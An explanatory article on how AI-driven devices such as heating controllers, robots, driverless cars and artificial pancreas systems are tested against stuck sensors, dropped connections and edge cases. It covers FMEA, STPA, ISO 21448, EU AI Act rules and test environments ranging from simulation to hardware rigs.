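# Testing AI-driven devices against unstable networks and faulty sensor data

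## What is tested: AI-driven devices, faults and edge cases

An AI-driven device is a physical product that uses a learned model to turn sensor readings into decisions or actions. Developers fit a learned model to recorded data instead of writing its rules by hand. Heating controllers, wearable heart monitors, warehouse robots and driverless cars can all be AI-driven devices. Because these devices act on the physical world, a wrong reading or a dropped connection can leave a house cold or cause a collision. Manufacturers therefore test them under these conditions before release, in simulation, on hardware rigs and in controlled real-world settings.

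### From sensor to actuator

Data pass through an AI-driven device in stages. A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as air temperature, into a number. Preprocessing removes impossible values, smooths noise and fills gaps. The model uses the cleaned numbers to compute an estimate or a proposed action. A decision stage turns that output into a command, often within fixed limits, and an actuator (a valve, a motor, a brake) carries it out. This changes the conditions that the sensors measure, and the cycle repeats.

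Errors can enter at these stages even when nothing has broken. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) reports that the motion sensors in household thermostats have a false positive rate of 3% but a true positive rate of only 33%, so they miss an occupant about two times in three. To compensate, the study's preprocessing fills in gaps between detections, using windows of up to 120 minutes, on the assumption that the occupant never left. Someone who goes out for half an hour and comes back may then count as present throughout.

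The model's place in the control system varies. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes heating and ventilation control in layers. Local controllers hold a temperature at its target, called the setpoint, and a supervisory layer above them chooses the setpoints. A learned model can tune an existing controller, replace it, share the work with a controller that plans ahead using a physical model, or only issue setpoints and schedules. This matters for testing because, if the model only issues setpoints, an ordinary thermostat still stands between a bad output and the boiler. If the model drives the valve directly, that protection is missing unless engineers add a substitute.

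Many devices also depend on a cloud service or a remote human helper. A cloud service may do planning that needs more data or computing power than the device has. According to an article in Red Hat Research Quarterly, nobody can fully eliminate network interruptions, so these devices must also work on weak connections. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes current robotaxis as a hybrid in which the computer does most of the driving and a remote assistant steps in for situations such as a traffic light whose colour the software cannot determine.

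### A heating controller with a stuck sensor

A hypothetical home heating controller has a temperature sensor in the living room, another in the hallway, and an occupancy sensor that detects movement. A small model on the device reads all three and switches the boiler on or off. A planner in the cloud combines the same readings with the weather forecast and, every 15 minutes, sends back a schedule of target temperatures. The target is 20 °C when people are at home and 18 °C when the house is empty.

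At 16:00 on a January day, it is 0 °C outside and low sun has warmed the house to 22 °C. The living-room sensor then sticks at 22 °C. Preprocessing rejects readings below 5 °C or above 35 °C, so the stuck reading passes. The hallway sensor still works, and its readings start to fall. In the training data, however, a cool hallway beside a warm living room usually meant that someone had opened the front door, so the model gives the hallway readings little weight and outputs that the house needs no heat. The planner uses the same 22 °C reading, so its schedules also include no heating.

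A simple heat balance, which Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give for a single zone, shows how fast the house cools:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{out} - T}{R} + Q$$

Here *T* is the indoor temperature, *C* the heat that the house stores per degree, *R* the resistance of its walls and windows to heat flow, and *Q* the heat coming in from the boiler, the sun, people and appliances. With the boiler off and the other gains left out, the solution is

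$$T(t) = T_{out} + (T_{start} - T_{out})\,e^{-t/RC}$$

Suppose that *RC* is 50 hours, a plausible value for a heavy, well-insulated house. The indoor temperature drops below 20 °C shortly before 21:00, below 18 °C at about 02:00, and to 16 °C by 08:00. By then the planner has sent about 64 schedules, all based on the same frozen number, and no part of the system has crashed or reported an error.

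Few trials have taken place in real homes. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) counted only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed residential tests of heating and cooling controllers that use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make better choices from a reward signal. They ran such a controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana, where it set the thermostat from measurements of indoor temperature and heating power. It used 20.9% less heat pump energy than a constant setpoint, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, at 2.6 to 38.3%. It also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times, which can happen without a sensor fault. Mulayim and colleagues also cite a comparison in a commercial building where controller failures often came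 from communication errors between programs rather than from the control algorithms, which is a reason to test that communication as well as the model.

### What a learned model changes

An older design would use a fixed threshold rule. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) compares its learned controllers with such a rule, which raises the heating setpoint when an occupied room is more than 0.5 °C below the comfort band and drops it to 18 °C when the room is empty. The rule uses the same readings as the learned controllers.

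This rule would also fail if the reading stuck at 22 °C, because it would leave the heating alone even in a cold room. But its behaviour is predictable. If the comfort band starts at 20 °C, an engineer can work out on paper that a reading stuck above 19.5 °C means no extra heat and one stuck below it means the heating never stops, then confirm both with a few tests. A learned model combines the stuck reading with the other sensors, the hour and perhaps the forecast, using thousands of fitted numbers. The same false 22 °C may leave the boiler off in the evening and switch it on at dawn. Testers can't predict this by reading the code, so they have to run the cases.

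The model will also return an answer for almost any input. A neural network, the most common kind of learned model, multiplies and adds its inputs, so any set of numbers of the right length produces an output. This arithmetic does not include a check that the inputs make sense together. The model's own confidence doesn't help much either. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed that classifiers built from ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always give high-confidence answers far from the data they learned from. This happens because, far from that data, the scores for the classes follow straight lines and the gap between them generally keeps widening. The result concerns classifiers, so it does not carry over directly to a model that outputs a boiler command. The paper also presents a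 training method that reduces the effect.

Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliable Virtual Sensing* that a corrupted sensor reading can mislead even when it stays within its valid physical range. They fed corrupted data to models that estimate one quantity from several others. In one example, a constant offset on one of six sensors in a wrist-worn device badly distorts the estimated heart rate. Under at least one kind of corruption, each model did worse than a predictor that always guesses the average.

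Barak Or's review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a system that keeps acting, with high apparent confidence, on a wrong picture of the world. Its listed affiliation is STATE16, a company Or heads. His example is a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. It needs 0.95 metres to stop, given a quarter-second delay before braking, a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 20 centimetres. If a pallet blocks part of the view and the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, it should not proceed. But an out-of-date map may still show the aisle as free, and then both the planner and the motor controller can accept the command to proceed.

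Confident errors also weaken the human backup. Koopman's first requirement for effective remote assistance is that the car must detect that it needs help. He calls this a huge technical challenge, because learned models tend to be over-confident in exactly the situations they have not learned. In the heating example, the device would never request help. The assistant also needs enough awareness of the scene, and enough time and control to resolve it, while the operator has to keep the assistant's own mistakes rare.

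One remedy is to compare the suspect reading with an independent estimate. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) uses a neural network to predict the temperature from past sensor data. The framework then selects either the measured or the predicted temperature, and the controller acts on it. This may well keep the house from getting cold, but it adds a second learned model that also needs testing.

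### The vocabulary of testing

Many engineers separate the cause of such an event from its visible result using the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A *fault* is the cause of wrong behaviour, here the stuck sensor. It produces an *error*, a wrong state inside the system, such as a stored value of 22 °C when the room is at 17 °C. A *failure* is behaviour of the whole device that breaks a requirement, such as leaving an occupied house below 18 °C. Many errors never become failures, and the same stuck sensor would do no harm in July. The paper calls a fault dormant as long as it causes no error. The terms also depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. A frozen output is a failure for the sensor's manufacturer but a component fault for the manufacturer of the heating controller.

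Avižienis and colleagues add that a system can fail because its specification did not describe its job adequately. A controller that lowers the target temperature to 18 °C whenever the occupancy sensor reports an empty house may follow its specification exactly, but a person reading in an armchair can still get cold if the sensor misses them.

The *operating conditions* are the stated range of places, weather, networks, users and sensor quality for which the manufacturer intends the device. For the heating controller, they might be outdoor temperatures from −15 to 35 °C, houses with ordinary broadband, and sensors accurate to half a degree. Setting this range takes judgement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) reports on a learned controller in degraded versions of a building that it had not encountered before. The controller was robust but used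 more energy in every version. A manufacturer would have to state whether such buildings fall within the operating conditions and how much extra energy use is acceptable in them.

A *predefined scenario* is a situation that testers write down before the test, with its conditions and the behaviour they expect. The January afternoon can serve as an example, with 0 °C outside, two people at home and a living-room reading that sticks at 22 °C at 16:00. The controller should stop using that sensor, warn the owner and heat the house using the hallway reading. Running on the remaining sensor is a *fallback*, meaning what the device does once its data, its model or its connection has become unreliable. Testers run the scenario by freezing the living-room reading themselves. Deliberately introducing a fault in this way is called *fault injection*.

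Testers also need a *test oracle*, the rule that decides whether the behaviour was acceptable. In this scenario, it could require that the warning arrives before midnight and that the hallway never drops below 18 °C. A separate thermometer must measure the hallway temperature, because the controller's own sensors may be faulty. *Coverage* is the share of a defined set of situations that the tests have exercised. If the testers have listed 50 scenarios and run 40 of them, they have covered 80% of the list, but that figure doesn't account for situations they didn't list.

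### Extremes, combinations and the unlisted

An *edge case* is a situation at the extreme of an operating condition, or a rare combination of conditions, that the device may meet in use. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), from the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, limits the term to one rare but plausible value and calls a rare combination of values a corner case. ARCADE's *Proceedings Workshop Edge cases* (2021), from a European project, notes that an industry specification and a United Nations working group defined the term differently. Koopman defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represents, however common it may be on the street.

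A single extreme value is the easiest edge case to test. For the heating controller, this could be a night at −15 °C, which testers can reach by lowering the simulated outdoor temperature step by step. Under Koopman's definition, a learned model can also have an edge case in the middle of the range. His example is a damp road, which falls between training data from dry days and wet ones. Similarly, a heating model trained on data from January and July might do worst in April.

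A combination of values can be a corner case even when each value is ordinary. The first version of the definition in BSI's *Corner case* (2020) described values that are each within the system's capabilities. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round. In the heated house, an occupant sits still for two hours, sun falls on the living-room sensor, and the broadband drops out just after the planner has sent a schedule for an empty house. All three are everyday events, but together they leave the occupant in an unheated room. Motion sensors are known to miss people who keep still, as *Automatic HVAC Control with Real-time Occupancy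 Recognition and Simulation-guided Model Predictive Control* (2017) explains.

There are also events that nobody has listed. ARCADE describes one school of thought in which new edge cases are unforeseen by definition, so engineers can find them only by monitoring vehicles in use. For example, a tenant might put a reptile tank with a heat lamp under the living-room sensor. Testers who had not foreseen this could still have given the controller a general check that flags any large and lasting disagreement between its two temperature sensors. The threshold is hard to choose. If the check requires a gap of 4 °C for an hour, it catches the stuck sensor of the January night at about 03:00, when the house is already below 18 °C. The same check with a 2 °C gap gives a warning before 22:00, but probably also on many sunny afternoons when nothing is wrong.

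## How the list of test scenarios is drawn up

The first requirement for the heating controller may be only "works in a home". Nobody can test that requirement, because it doesn't specify which homes, what weather or what counts as working. To turn it into executable tests, a team first states the operating conditions, then lists what can go wrong in each part, examines the commands that pass between the parts, adds incidents from earlier products, and finally sets numerical values for each scenario.

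### Operating conditions and faults

The operating conditions for outdoor temperature and sensor accuracy already have numbers. "Ordinary broadband" does not, so the team has to replace it with something measurable, for example a link that may fail for up to 24 hours at a time. The team also needs a range of houses. Their time constant *RC*, which was 50 hours in the January example, might run from 20 hours for a light building to 80 for a heavy one.

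Next, the team considers how each part can go wrong. A temperature sensor can stick, drift, become noisy or stop reporting. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, warns that dirt on a sensor, or even a software update, can gradually move the data away from what the model learned. For example, an update might make the living-room sensor round to whole degrees instead of tenths. Every reading would still be valid, but the model would now receive sudden one-degree jumps that never occurred in training.

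A common way to organise this work is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The team fills in a table, one row for each way in which a part can fail, and traces the consequences. It then rates each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three ratings to rank the rows. A part's "failure mode" in this method is a fault from the point of view of the whole device. With invented ratings, three rows for the heating controller might look like this:

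| Part and failure mode | What the controller does | Effect in the house | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-room sensor sticks at 22 °C | Leaves the boiler off | Below 18 °C after about ten hours, at 0 °C outside | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Occupancy sensor misses a person sitting still | Lowers the target to 18 °C | One person sits in a cool room | 4 | 9 | 8 | 288 |
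| Broadband link fails for a day | Follows the last schedule it received | Target may stay at 18 °C after people return | 5 | 6 | 2 | 60 |

Each row yields at least one scenario. Ranking the rows by the product of their ratings can mislead. The missed occupant ranks above the stuck sensor, although the stuck sensor can do far more harm. The ratings only show order, so an 8 for severity does not mean twice the harm of a 4, and the product of the ratings has no fixed meaning. A team can avoid this problem by sorting the rows by severity first.

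FMEA also considers the failure of only one part at a time. The failures in the second and third rows look mild on their own, but when they happen together, as in the earlier corner case, they can keep someone at 18 °C for a whole day.

### Harmful commands

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from possible harms instead of the system's parts. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as an occupant falling ill from cold or a frozen pipe bursting. It then lists the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. For the heating controller, these could be an occupied house below 18 °C, any house below 5 °C and an occupied house above 28 °C.

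The team then draws the control loop. The planner sends schedules to the controller, the controller switches the boiler on and off, and the sensors report the result to both. For each command, the team asks in what circumstances it would be harmful in any of four ways. For the command that switches the boiler on, the answers might be:

- **Not given.** The house is at 17 °C with people in it, but the boiler stays off because the living-room reading has stuck at 22 °C.
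- **Given.** The house is already at 27 °C on a sunny day, and the boiler starts because a reading has stuck at 15 °C.
- **Given too early or too late.** The boiler starts only when people come home. If it is just powerful enough to hold 20 °C when it is −15 °C outside, a house with an *RC* of 50 hours needs more than six hours to warm from 18 to 20 °C on a day at freezing point.
- **Stopped too soon or applied too long.** A reading sticks at 17 °C and the boiler never switches off. With the same boiler and house, the temperature rises from 20 to 28 °C in about 38 hours when it is 0 °C outside, but in about 19 hours when it is 10 °C.

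The last answer affects the choice of test conditions. A temperature reading stuck too high is most dangerous on a cold night, but one stuck too low overheats the house faster in mild weather. A team that runs all its sensor tests at −15 °C would miss the faster overheating.

The same questions apply to the planner's schedules. At 17:00 the planner sends a schedule for an empty house, with a target of 18 °C, but the network delays it. The residents come home, and at 17:15 the planner sends a new schedule with a target of 20 °C. The new schedule arrives at once, but the old one arrives after it and replaces it. If the link then fails before the next schedule is due at 17:30, the controller keeps the occupied house at 18 °C until the connection returns, even though the planner and controller have both worked as designed. To test this, the team delivers two schedules in reverse order and cuts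 the link. The analysis also produces a requirement to test, that the controller must ignore any schedule older than the one it is following.

The four questions cover the ways a command can be harmful, but the team still has to think of the causes. Even so, starting from the command helps with causes nobody foresees. A team that has never imagined a reptile tank under the sensor can still write down "the boiler stays off because the reading is higher than the room temperature" and test that.

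Some of the missing scenarios can come from service calls, recalls and field trials, which show what has already gone wrong, often in places the team considered safe. The communication errors that Mulayim and colleagues mention would justify a scenario where the planner restarts halfway through sending a schedule. It also makes sense to vary the hour, the weather and the house, since an incident rarely repeats exactly.

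### From a sentence to a single test

At this point each scenario is still a sentence, such as "the living-room sensor sticks at a comfortable temperature while people are at home in cold weather". Engineers who test automated vehicles call this a *functional* scenario. They turn it into a *logical* scenario by replacing its words with parameters and ranges, then choose one value from each range to get a *concrete* scenario, which a computer can run.

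| Parameter | Range (logical scenario) | One test (concrete scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature | −15 to 10 °C | −10 °C |
| Time constant of the house, *RC* | 20 to 80 hours | 30 hours |
| Value at which the reading sticks | 20 to 26 °C | 21.5 °C |
| Time at which it sticks | Any time of day | 17:30 |
| People at home | 1 to 5 | 2 |
| Broadband link | Working, or down for up to 24 hours | Working |

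The rule for passing can stay as it was for the January afternoon, with a warning before midnight and a hallway that never drops below 18 °C. The test starts with the whole house at 21.5 °C and ends at 08:00.

With these numbers, the test can distinguish between two designs. If the boiler stays off, the heat balance from the previous section puts the house below 18 °C at about 21:00, three and a half hours after the fault, compared with ten on the January night. A controller that waits for its two temperature sensors to differ by 4 °C for an hour warns at about 22:35 and fails. One that waits for a difference of 2 °C warns at about 20:30, when the hallway is still at 18.5 °C, and passes if the boiler then starts at once. That margin is only about half an hour, which could not be worked out from the original sentence.

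Choosing the ranges also takes judgement. The stuck values in this scenario start at 20 °C, so readings that stick too low need a separate scenario. Testing every combination of ten values for each of six parameters would take a million tests, so a team can run only a selection.

### Known and unknown hazards

Even a careful team can list only the scenarios that someone has thought of or already experienced. Carmakers call the rest "unknown" scenarios. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448, divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous.

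The standard applies only to road vehicles, but its four areas also work for the heating controller. An ordinary cold night is known and non-hazardous. A motion sensor that misses a person sitting still is known and hazardous. The reptile tank is unknown and hazardous until somebody reports it. The fourth area, unknown and non-hazardous, includes events such as a tenant moving a bookcase without affecting the readings.

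ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. It excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, a separate series of standards on malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. By analogy, the stuck temperature sensor would come under ISO 26262, and the motion sensor under ISO 21448, because missing people who keep still is a limit of its design. A team that followed only one of the standards would miss the scenarios covered by the other. ISO 21448 also covers communication with a remote operator or a back office when it can affect the vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard.

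The standard uses the term *triggering condition* for the circumstance that exposes such a weakness. An earlier draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives the example of a user who opens a door and unintentionally blocks a sensor's field of view.

Testing is meant to shrink both hazardous areas. *What is SOTIF*, a page from the simulation software maker Ansys, explains that engineers first try to discover unknown hazardous scenarios, then make the known ones harmless by improving the system or restricting the conditions in which it operates. For the reptile tank, the improvement could be the check on disagreeing temperature sensors. The restriction could be a line in the manual that forbids heat sources near the sensor, but this reduces the danger only if tenants read and obey it. A car's software can enforce a similar restriction itself, for example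 by refusing to drive in fog.

The two hazardous areas require different evidence. According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from ASAM, a standards body for automotive development and testing, a maker needs proof that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and that it is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones. Running the listed scenarios provides the first proof but reveals little about unknown scenarios, however often the team repeats the tests. Long-term vehicle tests, simulation and field monitoring, which the 2021 draft lists among the ways to validate a vehicle and monitor it in use, can reveal situations that nobody wrote down.

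The draft also explains how a maker might decide what risk is acceptable. The maker could use traffic statistics to derive a limit of one accident per *X* kilometres, though the draft doesn't give a value for *X*. It could also compare the risk with something drivers already handle. For instance, it could base the limit on how hard a lane-keeping system may steer by mistake on the push of a side wind.

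### What laws, standards and manufacturers require

None of the main rules for such testing sets a general pass mark for a device with a faulty sensor or a lost connection. Most also leave the maker to choose which faults to test and how severe to make them.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring the work described above, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the current text of the risk management provision, requires a provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and test the system before release. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider chooses the pass mark, but must do so before seeing the results.

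The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both inside the system and in its surroundings. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It does not list the faults or set a minimum time for which a device must cope with one.

Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers.

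Article 60 of the AI Act, on testing in real-world conditions before release, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The amendments extended it from Annex III to products in Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices. The provider needs a testing plan that describes the test's objectives, methods, monitoring, conduct, geographical area, population and duration, according to the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. An authority must approve the plan, although Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, which reproduces the original 2024 wording, shows that silence can count as approval where national law allows.

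These rules apply directly to only some of the devices in this field. A wearable heart monitor that counts as a medical device can fall directly under Articles 9 and 15. Driverless cars do not, because vehicle law is in Section B of Annex I and, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, most of the Act does not apply directly to products there. The 2026 amendments also moved machinery, which includes many warehouse robots, to Section B. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Each member state may decide whether to allow real-world testing of Section B products under a new Article 60a.

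An ordinary heating controller probably falls outside the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council explain in the amendments that an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience or better performance don't qualify. A controller sold to protect frail residents from the cold could have a safety function.

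The Australian government's *Statement 28* is more specific about methods. It requires government agencies to test response times and network load, use failure testing and fault injection, simulate edge cases and operate the system under extreme conditions. It does not specify which faults to inject, how severe to make them or what result is good enough, so an agency that injected a single mild fault might well comply.

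Two standards for automated vehicles require an argument instead of a score. UL 4600, an American standard whose drafting Koopman led, requires a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. Its long lists of hazards and faults for the maker to consider go further than the other texts, but it sets no pass marks for performance. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned models, including the quality of their training data. It too leaves the maker to set its own targets.

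Company policies can leave out network and sensor faults entirely. Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* covers AI that runs on consumer electronics, which include smart thermostats. It describes checks on training data, benchmarks for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. These measures suit a product that generates text or speech. The framework does not mention sensor faults, lost connections or edge cases.

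## Simulation, hardware rigs and controlled real settings

A team can run the same concrete scenario in very different places. The stuck-sensor test from the previous section runs from 17:30 to 08:00 on a cold night. A laptop can work through those 14.5 hours in about a second by solving equations for the house. A team that wants a real house has to wait for a real cold night. Other environments lie between these two:

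| Environment | What is real | What is modelled | What repeats exactly | Time for this test | Faults it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only simulation | The controller's software | House, weather, sensors, boiler, network | Everything, if the team fixes the random numbers | About a second | A slow processor, a loose connector, anything missing from the models |
| Hardware-in-the-loop rig | The software and the controller's own computer | House, weather, sensors, boiler | The simulated inputs, but not every delay inside the computer | 14.5 hours | Dirt, damp or sunlight on a sensor |
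| Climate chamber or shielded radio room | The whole device, with its sensors and radio | House, boiler, residents | Air or radio conditions, within the room's tolerance | 14.5 hours plus set-up | Draughts, furniture, people who open windows |
| Mock home | Device, building and boiler | Residents, who follow a script | The script, but usually not the weather | A night plus preparation | Problems specific to other houses or to unscripted behaviour |
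| Field trial | Everything except the injected faults | Nothing | Almost nothing | Weeks, with no guarantee of a cold night | Faults too dangerous to inject, most rare events |

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They point out that terms such as "hardware-in-the-loop" do not specify which parts of a test are real. They therefore classify six parts separately: the road and weather, the other road users, the car's sensors, its estimate of its own position, its steering and brakes, and its computer with the driving software. They also note that some simulators give different outcomes when a team repeats the same run.

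### Closed-loop and replayed tests

In a replay test, the team records the sensor readings from a real night, feeds them to the controller again and examines its commands. The test needs no model of the house, and the recording contains real sensor noise. Replay suits questions about a single step, such as whether preprocessing rejects an impossible value. In use, the controller's commands change the room and therefore the next reading, but recorded readings stay the same whatever the controller does.

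Suppose the team records a January night on which the boiler kept the whole house at 20 °C, then replays the data with the living-room reading changed to 22 °C. The model leaves the boiler off, but the hallway reading stays at 20 °C until morning because the boiler was on during the recording. The two readings never differ by more than 2 °C, so a check that waits for a 4 °C gap never gives a warning, and nothing in the data shows a cold house. In a closed-loop test, a simulated house responds to each command, so the team would see both the cold house and the late warning on that January night.

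Small errors can also build up. If a driverless car travelling at 10 metres per second heads one degree too far left, it drifts about 17 centimetres sideways every second. A replayed test doesn't show this drift, because each recorded image still comes from the middle of the lane. In a closed loop, the car is half a metre off centre after three seconds. It may then steer back, or meet a view of the road that was missing from its training data and steer even further away. Replay can therefore make an error look less or more serious than it is. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite earlier work in which replay and closed-loop tests disagreed about which inputs cause failures.

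### Faults in simulated robot arms

In closed-loop simulation, a team can inject faults that might break a real robot or hurt a bystander. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *EAST* with a simulated two-armed robot performing six tasks, such as handing over a block, hammering and opening a microwave. Two learned models controlled the robot in turn. Both use camera images and joint positions, and one also takes a written instruction. The researchers call the simulation a digital twin, although that term normally means a virtual copy of a physical system and no physical robot took part.

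Each test injects one of eight faults, such as a mask that hides the target object from the camera, an object with the wrong friction, commands that reach one arm late, or one hand letting go of the block before the other is ready. The software then checks whether the fault took effect, whether the robot reached the situation that the fault makes dangerous, whether it broke a safety rule, and whether it finished the task.

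In one set of 1,600 runs, every fault took effect. The robot broke a safety rule in 699 runs (44%) and handled the danger without breaking one in 531. In the other 370, it failed at its task without a confirmed encounter with the danger. Counting those 370 runs as safe would credit the robot with handling a danger it was not confirmed to have faced. Letting go too early led to a violation in all 200 runs with that fault, as expected, because the fault is itself an unsafe release.

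The robot could also succeed at its task and still break a rule, as happened in 82 of 515 valid runs in a later comparison. In one of these runs, Tian and colleagues changed the instruction "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot released the container in the wrong place but later completed the original task. Their rule counts any release more than 5 centimetres off horizontally, or 3 centimetres vertically, as a violation. With a light, empty container this might do no harm, so not all 82 runs were necessarily dangerous.

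No safety failures occurred in the 600 comparison runs without an injected fault. However, a run counted as a safety failure only if the robot met an injected danger, so this is weak evidence that the robot is safe when nothing has gone wrong. The comparison also included randomly chosen valid tests, which revealed 39 distinct kinds of failure against 27 for the planned selection, although the planned selection covered more combinations of task, model and fault.

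When Tian and colleagues repeated the 1,600 runs with the same random numbers, the safety-relevant behaviour matched every time. They call this a replay, but the robot and its surroundings still react to each other, so it is a closed-loop test run twice. The tests measure the delay to an arm in calls to the model (four in one example) instead of milliseconds, so a maker can't use the result to decide how slow a real connection may be. The researchers acknowledge that contact forces, sensing and controller timing may differ on a physical robot.

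### Virtual patients with diabetes

In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova in place of animal trials of the dosing algorithms for an "artificial pancreas", according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. The device is for people with type 1 diabetes, who produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. It measures glucose under the skin, computes a dose and pumps in insulin. Developers still have to test the algorithms in people after the simulation.

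The UVA/Padova simulator connects models of a patient, a glucose sensor and an insulin pump to the algorithm under test. Its developers drew the characteristics of its 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) at random from distributions that describe real patients. According to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, the model consists of 13 differential equations, with 36 parameters for each patient. *Diabetes Technology* reports that simulating a day takes less than two seconds. Colmegna, Toffanin and colleagues (2022), in *Recent Advances in Computer Simulation for Diabetes Treatment and Care*, credit such simulations with cutting the time from first design to human tests from years to months.

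The sensor model matters because the algorithm never receives the true blood sugar. The 2008 work already included sensor and pump errors. *Development of an Error Model for a Factory-Calibrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensor* presents a more recent model that researchers can add to simulators of this kind. It divides the sensor's error into a delay, a calibration error and random noise. The delay arises because glucose takes time to pass from the blood into the fluid under the skin, where the sensor sits. A simplified version looks like this:

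$$\tau\,\frac{dI}{dt} = B - I, \qquad y = aI + b + \varepsilon$$

Here *B* is the glucose level in the blood, *I* the level in the fluid, *τ* the delay and *y* the sensor reading. *a* and *b* describe the calibration error, and *ε* is the noise. Suppose blood sugar falls steadily by 2 mg/dL a minute and *τ* is 10 minutes. The level in the fluid is then 20 mg/dL above the level in the blood. When the blood reaches 70 mg/dL, a common threshold for low blood sugar, the fluid is still at 90, and a sensor that reads 10% too high shows 99. An algorithm that uses this reading without correcting it may keep giving insulin.

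This error model does not yet include brief disconnections or the false readings that occur when a wearer lies on the sensor. Other simulators can reproduce some of these problems. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes one from Cambridge University that can test missing sensor data, large calibration errors and communication failures, which researchers could not ethically cause in patients.

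The 2008 version of the virtual patients underestimated low blood sugar, and its developers revised it in 2013, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. In both versions, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. A 2017 version added variation over the day, as *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the simulator does not model physical activity. An algorithm could therefore do well with all 300 virtual patients and still give a dangerous dose to someone who goes running after lunch.

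Developers now use the simulator for learned controllers as well. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tested one on 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual children, in an open-source reimplementation of the simulator. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in such a test do not guarantee good results in people. It recommends using simulation to test extreme situations, check that an algorithm is stable and rule out poor designs.

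### Hardware rigs

The software tested in simulation may differ from the software customers receive. Developers often compress a model to fit a small computer, for example by storing its numbers with fewer digits. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test automated driving, described rerunning their simulations after such changes.

A hardware-in-the-loop rig runs the final software on the device's own computer. For the heating controller, a second computer calculates the heat balance, produces electrical signals that imitate the temperature sensors and reads the output that would switch the boiler. The team can cut the power while a schedule is arriving, or check whether the model still finishes its calculation on time during a software update. Driving rigs work the same way and are suited to testing timing faults such as dropped camera frames.

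A rig normally has to run in real time because the device's own clock does. This rules out very large sets of tests. The million combinations from the previous section would take about 23 days on one computer at two seconds each, but about 1,650 years on one rig at 14.5 hours each. Some faults also take a long time to appear. For example, a counter that stores elapsed milliseconds as a 32-bit number overflows after 49.7 days, and a shorter rig test can't show the effect unless the team sets the counter forward.

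### Laboratory rooms

A rig's imitation sensors have only the faults the team gives them. In a climate chamber, the real sensors measure real air, and faults can appear without anyone injecting them, such as when moisture condenses on a circuit board and makes a reading drift. The team can still close the loop if a computer reads the boiler command, calculates the temperature of the house and sets the chamber to match. The team needs two chambers to give the living-room and hallway sensors different temperatures.

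A shielded radio room lets a team test every new version of the software against the same fading wireless signal. The room's metal walls keep out other signals, while a channel emulator weakens, delays and reflects the device's signal as a building would. Network emulation on a cable can also delay or drop data, but it bypasses the device's radio, so it doesn't test how the radio tries to reconnect.

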